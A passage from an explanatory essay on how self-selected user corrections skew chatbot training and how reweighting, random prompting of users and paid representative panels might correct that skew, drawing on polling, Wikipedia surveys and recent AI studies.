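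In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) also had to decide which feedback from real conversations should apply to everyone who made the same request. They used a language model, which classified 47.9% of the feedback as applying to everyone, and a human checker agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its verdicts. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, other people's recipes shouldn't change. Few people would dispute that, but users often disagree about whether a joke about women is sexist or just a matter of taste.

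The main experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues gives the best evidence that corrections contain something a model can't supply by itself. They planted errors in replies to 500 difficult questions, for instance by swapping cause and effect or leaving out an essential detail. They then had one large and one small model revise the replies with and without simulated feedback, and repeated the test with 1,000 examples of feedback from real conversations.

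| Replies and model | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, small model | 26% | 53% |

A strong language model used as a judge often failed to pick the better revision. In real conversations where only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, the judge chose that revision in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that earlier researchers found feedback unhelpful because they relied on similar judges.

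The figures for real conversations are less certain than those for planted errors. A language model judged whether each problem had been solved. It agreed closely with human checkers on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the kappa for real conversations was only 0.24. The team tested revisions of single replies and did not train a model on them.

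Even so, models were worse at recognising a good correction when they could not have made it themselves. In a test on planted errors, the large model picked the small model's corrected reply 87.7% of the time if it could fix the same error unaided, and 72.2% if it needed feedback to do so. An automatic filter is therefore more likely to throw away a correction when the corrector has noticed something that the model misses, which is when correctors are most useful. These tests involved mistakes in code, mathematics and logic, where there is usually a right answer, and a filter may do worse with an insult that only some people recognise.

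### How training enlarges a skew

Standard training can make a model more skewed than the ratings it learns from. A modest difference between correctors and other users can almost completely reverse the model's behavior.

Take one conversation with two possible replies, A and B, and let p be the share of recorded choices that favour A. All the choices go into one pool and train one reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability q that the reward model gives to A being preferred depends only on the gap g between the two scores:

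q = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

Training minimises the average loss, −p ln(q) − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is lowest when q equals p. Solving for the gap gives

g = ln(p / (1 − p))

If 60% of choices favour A, the reward gap is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The reward model reproduces the 60% exactly, so the majority's share has not grown at this stage.

The growth comes from reinforcement learning. Companies usually don't let the chatbot's model chase high scores without limit, because it would end up producing strange text. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, equal to a number β times a standard measure of the distance between the two models' outputs (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Training should stop when a further small shift towards A would cost as much in penalty as it gains in score. For two replies, that happens when

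g = β × (ln(new odds of A) − ln(old odds of A))

which can be rearranged as

new odds of A = old odds of A × exp(g / β) = old odds of A × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10. Suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often. If 60% of correctors prefer A, the new odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model produces A about 98% of the time. If only 45% of all users prefer A, a model trained on everyone's choices would produce it about 12% of the time. The 15-point gap between correctors and all users becomes an 86-point gap in how often the model produces A.

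| Penalty strength β | A's share if 60% prefer it (correctors) | A's share if 45% prefer it (all users) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 40% | 29 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 27% | 62 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 12% | 86 |

At a β of 1 the model simply matches its raters, and below 1 it exaggerates their majority. Values well below 1 are common. Jin and colleagues used 0.01 in one of their methods, and at that strength the formula would turn a 51% majority into 98% of replies. (Their method uses scores only to pick the best and worst of several replies, so the formula is just a rough guide to it.)

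A little self-selection is enough to produce such a reversal. If people who prefer A are k times as likely to record a choice as people who prefer B, the odds of A in the ratings are k times the odds among all users. After training, the odds of A are therefore k^(1/β) times what they should have been. A k of about 1.8 is enough to raise A's share from 45% of users to 60% of ratings. Even if users are evenly split and those who prefer A are only 10% more likely to respond, a model trained with a β of 0.1 would produce A 72% of the time.

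Skew matters much less when it leaves the majority unchanged. In the earlier example based on ratings of image searches, an unbalanced mix of men and women raised the share who saw harm from 57% to 64%. If everyone who saw harm chose a milder reply and everyone else chose the original, training with a β of 0.1 would produce the milder reply 94% of the time at the 57% share and nearly 100% of the time at the 64% share. The effect is much larger for the reply that 30% of users found offensive but that was marked offensive in 56% of ratings. The milder reply should then almost never appear, but training on the ratings would produce it about 92% of the time.

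A large minority loses out even if the ratings aren't skewed. In the table's last row, 45% of users prefer A but see it 12% of the time. This comes from pooling everyone's choices into one score. Other ways of combining judgements could treat these users better.

The calculation assumes that there are only two replies, that the reward model has enough data to match the ratings exactly, that training continues until it reaches the best balance, and that nothing else in the reward favours either reply. Real training departs from all of these assumptions. A reward model applies what it learns in one conversation to similar ones, so a 60% majority in one conversation may blend with a 40% minority in another. Engineers often stop training early, and Meta's limit on win rates has a similar effect. The figures for a real model could therefore be much less extreme, although the model would usually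 favour the same reply.

Companies also combine several rewards, which lets them limit the enlargement. If users' ratings have weight w and the other rewards score A and B equally, the exponent becomes w/β instead of 1/β. If w and β are both 0.1, the model would produce A 60% of the time, as if there were no enlargement. OpenAI blamed the GPT-4o failure on a change in the balance between its reward signals, which fits this account.

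Using ratings only to rank candidate replies, as Meta now does, doesn't automatically avoid the problem. Suppose a model writes four replies to a conversation, each equally likely to be of type A or type B, and the company trains it to imitate the one with the highest score. If the scores favour A by any margin, the chosen reply will be A unless all four are B, so A will supply 94% of the examples whether 51% or 90% of raters prefer it. Because 60% of correctors prefer A, their ratings would produce this result, whereas ratings from all users, of whom 45% prefer A, would reduce its share to 6%.

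Meta reduces this risk by relying mainly on annotators' preferences and adding users' signals as extra scores. Volunteers' ratings then change which of two replies ranks higher mainly when the annotators' scores are close. For example, these ratings will have little effect on an insult that annotators have already marked down, but they could decide whether the next version learns to repeat an insult that annotators saw nothing wrong with.

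## Reweighting correctors to match all users

Training can enlarge a skew in users' ratings, so a company should remove the skew first. One method is reweighting, in which the company keeps every rating but counts some raters more than others, so that the raters match all the app's users on known traits such as age.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a survey of 1,999 people who use AI assistants, explains why such a sample should not be matched to the whole adult population, the usual target in polling. AI use rises steeply with education and falls with age, so weights based on all adults would pull the sample towards the profile of people who don't use AI.

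### How much a small correlation matters

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error in any sample average is the product of three numbers:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error is the average opinion among respondents minus the average among everyone. The share of people who respond is f. The standard deviation σ measures how much opinions vary, and for a yes-or-no question it is at most 0.5, when people split evenly. The correlation ρ measures how strongly responding is associated with holding a particular opinion, across everyone. The formula is algebra, so it holds for any sample, however it was selected, as long as people answer truthfully.

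Suppose an app has a million users, half of whom would find a certain reply harmful, and 1% of all users rate it. If ρ is 0.05, the error is 0.05 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 0.25. About 75% of raters will therefore call the reply harmful, although only 50% of users would.

Even a correlation of 0.05 between finding a reply harmful and rating it can reflect a large skew. With a 1% response rate and evenly split opinion, it means that users who find the reply harmful are three times as likely to rate it as users who don't. The highest possible correlation under these conditions is about 0.1, which occurs only if every respondent holds the same opinion.

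Meng also calculates how many randomly chosen people would give an equally accurate average. The number is roughly

f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

which comes to about four here. The company has 10,000 ratings, but they estimate its users' average opinion no better than four ratings from users picked at random. If the app grew to ten million users with the same response rate and correlation, it would have 100,000 ratings, still worth about four. A higher response rate would help more. At 10%, with the same correlation, the error would fall to 7.5 points.

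Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. In a large online survey, the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump appeared to be only about −0.005. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would give an estimate only about as accurate as a random sample of 400. An analyst who used the textbook formula would report a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points, when the true margin was about five points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people surer of a misleading estimate.

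A company can't use the formula to calculate its own error, because it can't work out ρ from the ratings alone. They come only from users who responded, so there is no data on the other users for comparison. But the formula does show that reweighting has to bring ρ closer to zero. Halving ρ quadruples the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate.

### Counting some ratings more than others

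Suppose the million users belong to two groups and have all seen the same remark. Members of group A are more likely to find it harmful and more likely to rate it.

| | Group A | Group B | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 300,000 | 700,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who rate the remark | 2% | 0.5% | 0.95% |
| Ratings | 6,000 | 3,500 | 9,500 |
| Ratings of "harmful" | 5,400 | 1,400 | 6,800 |
| Share of ratings that are "harmful" | 90% | 40% | 72% |

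If the raters in each group are typical of that group, the true share of users who find the remark harmful is 55%. The raw figure of 72% is too high because group A makes up 30% of users but supplies 63% of the ratings.

Post-stratification corrects the skew by averaging the ratings within each group and then weighting each average by the group's share of users. If one group makes up 30% of users and has an average rating of 90%, and the other makes up 70% and has an average of 40%, the estimate for all users is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%.

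Inverse probability weighting gives the same answer by weighting each rating by one divided by the chance that such a person would leave a rating. A rating from group A gets a weight of 1/0.02, or 50, because it stands for 50 users, and a rating from group B gets a weight of 200. The "harmful" ratings then stand for 5,400 × 50 + 1,400 × 200 users, or 550,000 out of a million. This method is more convenient when the company estimates people's chance of responding from many traits, including ones that don't divide neatly into groups, such as hours of use.

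A company may know how many of its users are women and how many are under 25, but not how many are women under 25. It can then use raking, which *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) describes alongside post-stratification. The company weights the correctors so that their gender split matches that of all users, then adjusts the weights to match the age split. The second adjustment shifts the gender split slightly, so the company repeats both steps until both splits match.

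### When offence prompts the rating

All these methods assume that, within each group, people who give ratings make the same judgments that the others would. This is doubtful for corrections, because being offended is a large part of why people make them.

In the example, suppose that members of group B who find the remark harmful are twice as likely to rate it as the rest of group B. If the group still leaves 3,500 ratings, 2,000 of them (57%) will be "harmful", and the raw figure for all users rises to 78%. Post-stratification lowers it to 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 57%, or 67%. The true figure is still 55%, so reweighting has removed about half of the error.

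Statisticians call such judgements missing not at random, meaning that whether someone gives a judgement depends on what that judgement would have been. The remaining error can reverse a majority. If only 25% of group B found the remark harmful, the true figure for all users would be 44.5%, but reweighting would give 55%. Suppose everyone who found it harmful preferred a milder reply and everyone else preferred the original. A model trained on the reweighted ratings would produce the milder reply about 88% of the time, according to the earlier formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty strength of 0.1. If it learned from all users equally, it would do so about 10% of the time.

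The company can't find this remaining error by studying its log more carefully. Group B's 700,000 members left 2,000 ratings of "harmful" and 1,500 of "not harmful". Each row of the next table would produce exactly those numbers.

| Members of B who find the remark harmful | Share of them who rate it | Share of other members who rate it | All users who find it harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 67% |
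| 40% | 0.71% | 0.36% | 55% |
| 20% | 1.43% | 0.27% | 41% |

For each group, the company has two counts but needs three numbers: how many people are offended, how often they rate, and how often the others rate. Splitting users into smaller groups doesn't solve this, since each new group adds two counts and three unknowns. It does help if people within the smaller groups are more alike in what makes them respond. Otherwise the company needs information from outside the log, such as ratings from users it picks at random.

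### A Wikipedia survey and an Xbox poll

Researchers used outside information to correct the 2008 survey that had put women at 12.7% of Wikipedia's editors. The survey had appeared as a notice on every Wikipedia page, so people who only read the site answered it too. Women were 39.9% of the adult American readers who responded. In a nationally representative telephone survey that the Pew Research Center conducted a few weeks later, women were 49.0% of Wikipedia's American readers. Women had evidently been less willing than men to answer the notice.

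*The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited* (Hill and Shaw, 2013) combined the two surveys to estimate how likely an American reader was to answer the notice, given their age, gender, education, marital status and a few other traits. It then weighted each editor by one divided by that probability. This raised women's estimated share from 17.8% to 22.7% of American editors and from 12.7% to 16.1% of all editors. Parents' estimated share rose more, from 14.4% to 25.3% of all editors.

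These figures depend on two assumptions that the data can't test: that the traits measured in both surveys account for all the self-selection, and that a given trait affects editors' willingness to answer in the same way as readers'. Hill and Shaw explain that the second could fail because women face more obstacles to editing than men, so those who do edit may be unusually committed and unusually willing to fill in a survey. In that case the original 12.7% could already be too high, and the correction would increase the error. Weights from American readers also couldn't correct for the survey's surplus of Russian speakers.

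But the correction was possible only because readers had answered the same survey as editors. Hill and Shaw could not apply it to later surveys that went only to editors. A company that wants to know who its correctors are should therefore also ask the same questions of users who have never corrected anything.

Reweighting had a much clearer success in the 2012 US presidential election, where the estimates could be checked against the result. For *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (2015), Wang, Rothschild and colleagues polled people on the Xbox gaming platform every day for the last 45 days of the campaign, collecting 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men were 93% of respondents but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 were 65% of respondents but 19% of voters. The unweighted answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

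To correct them, Wang and colleagues divided people by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and their vote in 2008. This produced 176,256 possible groups with an average of about two respondents each, too few to rely on each group's average answer. They instead used a multilevel model, which estimates how opinion varies with each trait and relies more on answers from similar groups when a group has few members. Its estimate for older women in Vermont, for instance, draws on older women elsewhere and on other people in Vermont. The researchers then weighted the groups by their share of voters in exit polls from the previous presidential election.

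On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Barack Obama's support was 0.6 percentage points from the actual result. Among women aged 65 and over, a group few people would expect to use an Xbox, the estimate was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the exit poll.

This success owes a lot to the questions about politics. Someone's party and last vote predict their next vote well, so fewer remaining differences between people could affect both their opinion and their willingness to answer. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) found that much of the apparent movement in the polls disappeared after they adjusted for party. The rates at which Democrats and Republicans answered had shifted during the campaign, while few people had changed their minds. Gelman, Goel and colleagues, in *The Mythical Swing Voter*, found that campaign events changed who answered each day more than they changed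 how people meant to vote. In the same way, a surge of complaints after an unpopular app update could come partly from annoyed users rating more often.

Weighting by age and gender alone often doesn't remove enough of the skew. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the bias. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) reports that testing an AI model's reasoning only on problems it answered correctly raised one result about seven percentage points above its known true value. Weights based on the number of steps in each problem removed 23% of that error, and a more flexible version removed 34%.

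A chatbot company has no obvious equivalent of a person's last vote, which pollsters can use for reweighting. Attitude to AI might be one candidate. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI's annotations of tables about emissions, and those with more negative attitudes to AI changed its work more often. They wrongly changed more correct answers, but they missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. Reweighting by age and sex may not capture this attitude, since two women of the same age could easily differ in it. But a company that gave sceptics less weight to match its users better would get more typical judgements but less accurate ones wherever there is a right answer.

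### Correcting a chatbot's average rating

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) applied these ideas to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Morandi and Viswanathan wanted to estimate what share of a chatbot's replies its users would find satisfactory, when only a few users rate replies and dissatisfied users do so more often.

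They tested their method on UltraFeedback, a public collection of chatbot replies that GPT-4 had scored out of 10. They counted a score of 7 or more as satisfactory, which 62.5% of replies achieved. Software then sorted the conversations into 18 topics and discarded about half because they fitted none. The researchers hid GPT-4's scores and simulated users who rated only some of the replies. In the main test, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely as satisfied ones to give a rating, depending on the topic.

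Only 26% of the simulated ratings were positive, while the true satisfaction rate was 62%. Inverse probability weighting by topic raised the estimate to 38%. It corrected for some topics attracting more ratings than others, but not for unhappy users rating more often within a topic. Morandi and Viswanathan also tried four Bayesian models, which combine data with prior assumptions, and gave them only vague assumptions about how often people rate. The models' estimates were off by 22 to 33 points, and one of them was too high, at 85%.

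A fifth model did much better, with an estimate of 55%, less than eight points from the truth. It started by assuming that satisfied users rate about 7% of replies and that dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to rate, and it allowed both figures to vary by topic. The researchers repeated the test with different gaps between satisfied and dissatisfied users. The next table gives the size of the error in percentage points.

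| How many times as likely dissatisfied users could be to rate | Raw ratings | Inverse probability weighting | Model with prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| Up to 3 | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| Up to 10 | 36 | 25 | 8 |
| Up to 30 | 43 | 31 | 13 |

(The paper's abstract puts the raw error at 25 to 43 points across these tests, but the detailed results begin at 2.5.)

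Prior knowledge greatly improved the estimate when dissatisfied users did rate more, but otherwise made it worse than the raw ratings, because the model corrected for a difference that didn't exist.

The prior assumptions also suited the simulation unusually well. Morandi and Viswanathan drew satisfied users' rating rates from a range of 2% to 12%, and the model's starting figure of 7% is the midpoint. A real company would have to get its figures elsewhere, and the researchers suggest using the total numbers of thumbs up and thumbs down, which any company can see. If there are twice as many thumbs down as thumbs up, the company can start by assuming that dissatisfied users are twice as likely to rate.

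But that follows only if half of all replies are satisfactory. If 30% are, the same totals mean that dissatisfied users are slightly less likely to rate than satisfied ones. If 70% are, they are nearly five times as likely. Morandi and Viswanathan reply that their assumptions are loose enough to allow for this range, so the method isn't circular. The model can indeed move away from its starting figures, but the range runs from no real bias to a severe one, and the company's guess about its chatbot's quality will influence the estimate of that quality. A single assumption may also not suit a whole companion app, since Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of good to bad ratings varies with what people are doing.

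The model's 95% range contained the true figure in all 50 repetitions of the main test, so it did not understate the uncertainty. But the range was typically about 40 percentage points wide. In the first run it ran from 38% to 72%, so a company with that result would not know whether most of its users were satisfied.

A company also cannot choose the best correction by checking which one predicts new ratings from volunteers, because those ratings only test how well a model describes volunteers. The successful model and a simpler one predicted the simulated ratings about equally well, although the simpler one was wrong about users' satisfaction by 26 points.

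Morandi and Viswanathan estimate an average but don't use it to train a chatbot. Their method could help a company judge whether a new version satisfies more people than the last one. But it sorts conversations by topic and doesn't account for who the users are, so if women object to a remark that most men ignore, the estimate won't show the difference.

### What a company would need to know about its users

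To weight ratings by gender or sexual orientation, a company must know each rater's gender or orientation and each group's share of all its users. It could ask, but some people will refuse, and those who refuse may differ from those who answer. It could also have software guess from the chats, but people tell companion chatbots about their sexuality, health and relationships because the conversation feels private. Labelling them this way would itself do harm, even if the aim were fairer training.

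Privacy protections, such as Anthropic's separation of feedback from users' IDs, can also make reweighting harder. A company could avoid this problem by attaching a weight or a category to each rating before removing the ID. The categories would have to be broad, because an unusually large weight could identify someone as one of the few raters from a particular group. Morandi and Viswanathan do not discuss these matters and assume that the company has already dealt with them.

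Unlike most pollsters, companies have records of how every user behaves, including those who never rate anything. These records show how long users have had the app, how many hours they spend on it and which characters they choose. These traits may well predict corrections better than age does. If correctors are unusually attached to their companions, weighting by hours of use would remove some of that difference without a survey. It would not account for people who have already left because of an insult.

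Some groups may have no raters. If nobody over 70 has rated a certain kind of remark, there are no ratings to give more weight to. The company can merge these users with people in their sixties or estimate their ratings with a multilevel model, but either way it assumes that people over 70 judge as the most similar groups do.

Reweighting also lets a single rating noticeably shift the estimate when a group has only a few raters. Suppose 200,000 of the million users are over 50, and only 20 of the app's 9,500 ratings come from them. Each of those 20 ratings gets a weight of 10,000, compared with about 84 for everyone else's. One older user who presses the wrong button then shifts the estimate for the whole app by one percentage point.

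A common formula expresses this loss as the number of equally weighted ratings that would be as precise:

effective number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is about 480, so weighting loses most of the precision of 9,500 ratings. Unlike Meng's figure, this one covers only random error and ignores any remaining skew. Meng's version of the identity for weighted samples shows that, with weights this uneven, ρ has to fall by more than three-quarters before reweighting helps. Analysts often trim the largest weights to make the estimate steadier, but this brings back some of the skew that the weights were meant to remove.

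Small errors in the estimated chance of responding matter most for people who rarely respond. If the company thinks one in 10,000 members of a group leaves a rating, when one in 5,000 does, it will count each rater from that group twice as much as it should.

Finally, a few people may leave a large share of the ratings. Suppose 1,000 users each rate one reply and ten users each rate 100. The ten are about 1% of the raters but leave half of the ratings. Weights for age and gender wouldn't change that, so the company also has to divide each person's weight among their ratings, or cap how many it uses. The Xbox pollsters let people answer only once a day.

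Heavy raters also make the results look more certain than they are, because 100 ratings from one person reveal much less about users in general than one rating from each of 100 people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that differences between AI systems become less statistically significant once the analysis accounts for raters' individual habits. This analysis needs a lasting identifier for each rater, which public datasets often lack. A company that removes all user identifiers from its feedback log would have the same problem.

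### Weights in reward-model training

It is easy to add weights to the training of a reward model. Ordinary training minimises the sum of −ln P over all pairs of replies, where P is the model's probability for the recorded preference. With weights, it minimises

−Σ wᵢ ln Pᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of the person who gave preference i. In the example with two groups, a preference from group B would count four times as much as one from group A. If the model had to give a single score to the remark, it would settle on the 55% of all users and no longer on the 72% of raters.

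Real conversations are rarely identical, and most replies have at most one rating. A large reward model may be able to fit nearly every rating separately. The weights would then make little difference, because the model would rarely have to fit one rating at the expense of another. They matter more where the model has to treat many similar conversations alike.

The technique comes partly from recommender systems, the software that chooses which films or products to show people. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) weights each response by one divided by the chance that the user saw the item. A platform can record that chance because it decides what to display. Chatbot users decide for themselves whether to submit a correction, so the company has to estimate the chance that they will, and its data may not be sufficient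 to do so.

Two methods from 2026 try to do this for chatbots. People give feedback mainly on replies they feel strongly about, so *CausalRM* weights each training example according to the estimated probability that a user would give feedback on that reply. It also allows for mistaken ratings.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents the other method, ImplicitRM. It learns from actions that suggest approval, such as copying a reply. Because a user may like a reply without copying it, the method trains two models together. One predicts whether a reply is good, and the other predicts whether a user would act on a reply of that kind. The method uses both to estimate how likely it is that each uncopied reply was good.

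The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets by hiding the real ratings and simulating users who acted on only some of the replies they liked. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, ImplicitRM explained 79% of the variation in the true judgements, compared with 55% for an ordinary reward model. When the researchers stopped it from learning that some replies attract more action than others, the figure fell to 65%. Plain inverse probability weighting helped slightly on the safety data, made almost no difference on UltraFeedback, and did worse than no correction on the third dataset.

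The researchers then used the reward models to train chatbots. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.93 on HarmBench, a safety test, when trained with ImplicitRM, and 0.84 when trained with the ordinary reward model. This is direct evidence that correcting for users who don't give feedback can improve a finished chatbot, at least when researchers simulate the missing feedback.

The method still has more unknowns than the data can determine. If users copy 6% of replies of a certain kind, they might like 60% of them and copy a tenth of those, or like 12% and copy half of those. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if its estimated probabilities are correct, but the number of copies can't confirm that they are.

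ImplicitRM also estimates the chance of feedback from the conversation and the reply, with no information about the user. It can learn that people rarely react to small talk, but not that women react to a demeaning joke more often than men do, so it can't adjust the ratings for that difference.

Other researchers account for differences between people, but for other purposes. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a method that identifies attentive users by how often they prefer the stronger of two models, and trains only on their choices. This removes careless clicks, but it could also exclude people who sincerely prefer the weaker model's replies, and the remaining users may be no more typical than the original group. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses demographic weights, including weights proportional to each group's share of the population, but applies them when a finished model predicts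 how people would answer a survey question, not during training.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a reward model on volunteers' ratings, weights those ratings by who the volunteers are, and checks the resulting chatbot against the judgement of all users. A company with a large app could run one fairly cheaply, since it already has the ratings and usage records. To check the chatbot, it would still need some ratings from people who don't normally give any.

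## Recruiting the people who do not volunteer

Reweighting only makes better use of responses from people who already give them. A company could instead seek corrections from people who would never offer them unasked. Wikipedia's volunteers and the Wikimedia Foundation have tried something similar for more than a decade, and have changed what the encyclopedia covers much more than who writes it.

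### Filling gaps without changing the editors

Volunteers founded Women in Red in July 2015 to write Wikipedia's missing articles about women. The name refers to Wikipedia's red links, which mark pages that don't exist yet. Members compile lists of women who may deserve an article and hold edit-a-thons, events where experienced editors teach newcomers and everyone writes on a shared theme. Art+Feminism, a similar campaign about women artists, began in 2014, and more than 20,000 people have taken part in its events.

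Women's share of biographies on English Wikipedia rose from about 15% in July 2015 to 16.8% at the end of 2016 and about 20% in 2024. The Women in Red project reportedly produced some 175,000 articles in its first five years, but other people would probably have written many of these anyway. In June 2024 the English edition had almost 400,000 biographies of women out of roughly two million. Without those 175,000 articles, women's share would have been about 12%, lower than before the project started. If other people would have written half of them, the share without the project would have been about 16%, so the project would still account for most of the rise.

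Narrower evidence also suggests the campaign matters. Volunteers affiliated with Women in Red wrote nearly half of the women's biographies in Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar's census of biology professors, the group in which women overtook men in 2022.

The make-up of Wikipedia's editors has hardly changed. In 2011 Sue Gardner, then head of the Wikimedia Foundation, set a target of 25% women among editors by 2015. Jimmy Wales admitted in August 2014 that "we've completely failed", according to the Centre for Internet and Society's *Another 5 years*. In a later interview with TheJournal.ie, Wales still saw no "real progress", though he called the numbers "kind of all mushy". Women were 14% of respondents in the 2024 survey. If the number of other editors stayed the same, Wikipedia would need about twice as many women to reach 25%.

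Edit-a-thons can produce good articles about women without recruiting women who keep editing, because participants may never edit again and men can write about women too. Rebecca MacKinnon, a vice-president of the Wikimedia Foundation, calls edit-a-thons important tools but argues that closing the gender gap also requires editors to elect women to positions of authority (interview reported in Bach, *Bridging the Online Gender Gap*).

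A chatbot company could copy the first half of this fairly easily. If it knows that its companions insult disabled users and that few people report it, it can pay people to write test conversations and better replies. But this works only for gaps that somebody already knows about. For harms the company hasn't thought of, it needs judgements from different people.

### Helping newcomers to stay

Persuading people to try editing serves this purpose only if some of them stay. English Wikipedia's software assigns every new account a volunteer mentor, chosen at random from those available. Newcomers can send their mentor questions, but about a quarter never get a reply. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (Zhou, Chen and Budak, 2026) uses the first questions of 34,073 newcomers to examine whether a reply made a difference.

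Newcomers who got a reply were 4.6 percentage points more likely to edit an article in the next 14 days, but more than half of that difference arose because mentors tended to answer people who were already more likely to edit. To adjust for this, Zhou and colleagues used 164 characteristics, such as earlier edits and the wording of the question, to estimate each newcomer's chance of getting a reply, then compared people with similar chances. The difference shrank to 1.8 points. Of those with a reply, 22.2% edited an article, compared with an estimated 20.3% without one.

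Most of the later differences were too small to separate from chance, although newcomers with a reply were 1.5 percentage points more likely to edit at least once in the second half of the year. When the researchers started the 14 days at the same moment for both groups, the effect over those days was about half as large and could have been zero. Mentors were assigned at random but replies were not, so newcomers who got a reply may also have differed from the rest in ways that the 164 characteristics missed.

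Gender wasn't among those characteristics, so the comparison can't show whether mentoring changes the gender mix of editors. Any change would probably be small. A reply made newcomers about 9% more likely to edit. Even if that effect lasted forever and only women benefited, women's share of editors would rise from 14% to about 15%.

Replies helped most with questions about rules or about the newcomer's own earlier edits, and had no detectable effect on people who didn't know what to work on. This could be a problem for recruitment campaigns, which may bring in willing people who have no article in mind. Zhou and colleagues also review earlier experiments, which had mixed results. On the German edition, 42% of newcomers who received a symbolic award were active the next month, compared with 35% of those who didn't. An interactive tutorial on the English edition didn't increase contributions,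 and a new homepage for beginners led slightly more people to make a first edit but didn't lead more of them to stay.

### Asking users at random

Chatbot companies can recruit people who do not volunteer more easily than Wikipedia can, because a user can judge a reply in a few seconds, while a Wikipedia editor has to learn the rules, find sources and perhaps defend the edit for a month. The company can pick a user at random and display a short question beneath one of the replies they have just received, asking, for example, whether anything in it was demeaning.

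Some people will ignore the question, so self-selection won't disappear. But it may shrink a great deal, because answering takes less initiative than complaining. In the earlier example of a reply that half of all users would find harmful, 75% of the unprompted ratings called it harmful. If 33% of the offended users and 27% of the others answered the question, the figure would be 55%.

Such a sample can be small, since a thousand answers would give a margin of error of about three percentage points from chance alone. With a response rate of 30%, the company would have to prompt about 3,300 people, or one in every 300 on an app with a million users. The main drawback is that the prompts annoy users, particularly in role-play, where a rating box in the middle of a love scene reminds them that a company is watching.

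The answers would also show how often people who never complain would have objected, which is the information reweighting lacks. They wouldn't cover people who had already left the app. Random prompting is also a poor way to discover rare harms. If one reply in 10,000 is demeaning, a thousand answers about random replies have only about a 10% chance of covering a demeaning one.

### What paid panels have found

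A company can pay a group of people chosen to resemble the target population instead of interrupting its users. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the research website Prolific. They held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked them to hold some conversations about their values and some about a subject that people in their community disagree about. Participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, so their pay came to roughly £16,000 in total, a very small sum for an AI company.

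Kirk and colleagues then tested whether it matters who is on the panel. They let different groups of participants choose a favourite model, and measured how highly everyone else had rated that model. Panels of 100 American men tended to choose models that served the American sample less well than those chosen by 100 representative people. Panels of 100 white people did slightly better for the whole sample on average, but worse for people who weren't white, which a company looking only at the average would have missed.

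No panel could have pleased everybody. Even the most popular model, when offered, had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's first choice.

People can also set rules for a chatbot without rating its replies. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants cast 38,252 votes. One person's proposal, "Never sexually harass", became a rule in the final list. Anthropic then trained a model that used these rules to choose between possible replies, so the participants did not have to.

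Huang and colleagues compared this model with one that differed only in being trained on rules Anthropic had published. The public's model was less biased on all nine social dimensions of a test that measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves out the relevant facts. Both models did about equally well in maths and language. This is good evidence that public input can change a finished model without making it less capable. It doesn't show that a representative panel is better than a group of volunteers, because the researchers didn't train a third model on volunteers' rules.

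The sample matched American adults in age, gender, income and region, but not in race, which the survey company's tools couldn't track. The researchers also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI.

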